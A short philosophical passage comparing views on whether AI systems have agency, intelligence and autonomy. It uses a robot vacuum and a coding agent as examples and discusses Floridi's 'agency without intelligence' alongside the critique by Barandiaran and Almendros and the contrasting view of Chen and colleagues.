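Agency isn't sufficient for general intelligence. A robotic vacuum cleaner can start itself to check for dust and stop when the floor is clean. It works toward a goal without prompting, so in one respect it has more autonomy than a chatbot that waits for a message. But it can do only one kind of thing, and making it more persistent wouldn't change that.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi has described language models as "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros explain that he requires an agent to be able to perform certain actions without outside control. They consider this definition too liberal because it leaves out purpose. Someone who reaches for a bicycle is acting, but someone pushed toward it by the wind isn't. Likewise, they think not every output of a machine counts as an action.

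Chen and colleagues, by contrast, consider similar systems intelligent but not autonomous. Floridi was writing in 2023 about much weaker models, which might explain why he thought they lacked intelligence, but not why Chen and colleagues found less agency in better models. They apply different standards for agency. A coding agent that spends a day fixing an assigned bug roughly meets Floridi's standard, because it acts without step-by-step control. It lacks autonomy in Chen and colleagues' sense, because it didn't choose the bug or start the job.
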